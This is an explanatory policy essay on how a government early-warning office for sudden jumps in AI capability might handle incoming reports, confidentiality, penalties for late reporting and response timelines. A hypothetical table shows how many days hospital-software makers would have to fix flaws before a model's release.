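Over-reporting could overwhelm an office of this size. Developers who can be fined for not reporting may report every odd test score. An office that can handle 1,000 reports a year but receives 2,000 would have a backlog of 500 after six months, and a new report would then wait six months if staff took them in order. Sorting reports by urgency helps only if staff can recognise the most dangerous ones at first sight.

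A standard form would make that easier. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest a scoring scheme like the one America's cybersecurity agency uses for software flaws. For capability jumps, the form should also record the earlier scores, the harness and the number of attempts.

Their reports would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which competitors and spies would most want. The office can judge how dangerous a model is almost as well without these details. The omission matters more when officials ask how soon other developers will reach the same capability, because the answer may depend on whether the gain came from a method that others could copy.

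Some researchers think companies exaggerate the need for secrecy. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that most leading developers probably already know the industry's general technical measures, so publishing them would change little. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs, which may be suitable to share only with the government. A sudden jump would often count as a recent breakthrough, so a confidential channel is more realistic than publication.

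Confidentiality and legal protection also make companies more willing to report early. Moran's bill would bar courts from using a report as evidence against the developer and governments from using it to regulate the developer. Agencies could still act on the report to prevent a danger to the public, but lawyers might not decide in time whether an action counts as prevention or regulation.

Penalties for late reporting vary widely. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer that the law covers. Moran's bill would allow up to $2 million per day, so a 30-day delay could cost $60 million. Even that may be small compared with the value of launching a model a month before a competitor.

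### What a warning is worth without a response

The most serious objection to an early-warning office is that the people it warns might have no plan for responding. Kraprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that no agency is clearly responsible for responding to particular AI threats, and they created the working groups for that reason. The state laws go less far, allowing but not requiring officials in California, New York and Illinois to forward incident reports to other agencies.

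The value of a warning depends on how much time it leaves. In the hypothetical run, the developer plans to release the model on day 90, and the makers of hospital software need 60 days to fix the flaws it can now exploit. Each official report takes three days to reach the software makers.

| How the defenders learn of the jump | Day | Days left before release |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day report, counted from the reruns | 21 | 69 |
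| Voluntary report after the full assessment | 28 | 62 |
| Three-monthly summary, on average | 73 | 17 |
| Public release | 90 | 0 |

Either of the first two routes would leave enough time if the work began at once. If the agencies first spent 30 days deciding which of them was in charge, even the seven-day report would leave only 39 days for repairs.

The developer could solve this by postponing the release or by giving the software makers early access to the model so they could find the flaws themselves. Both measures are much easier to agree on before a jump than after one, when the company has a launch date and the agencies have no experience of working together. An advance agreement could specify which test results would delay a release, who would receive early access and which official could end the delay.
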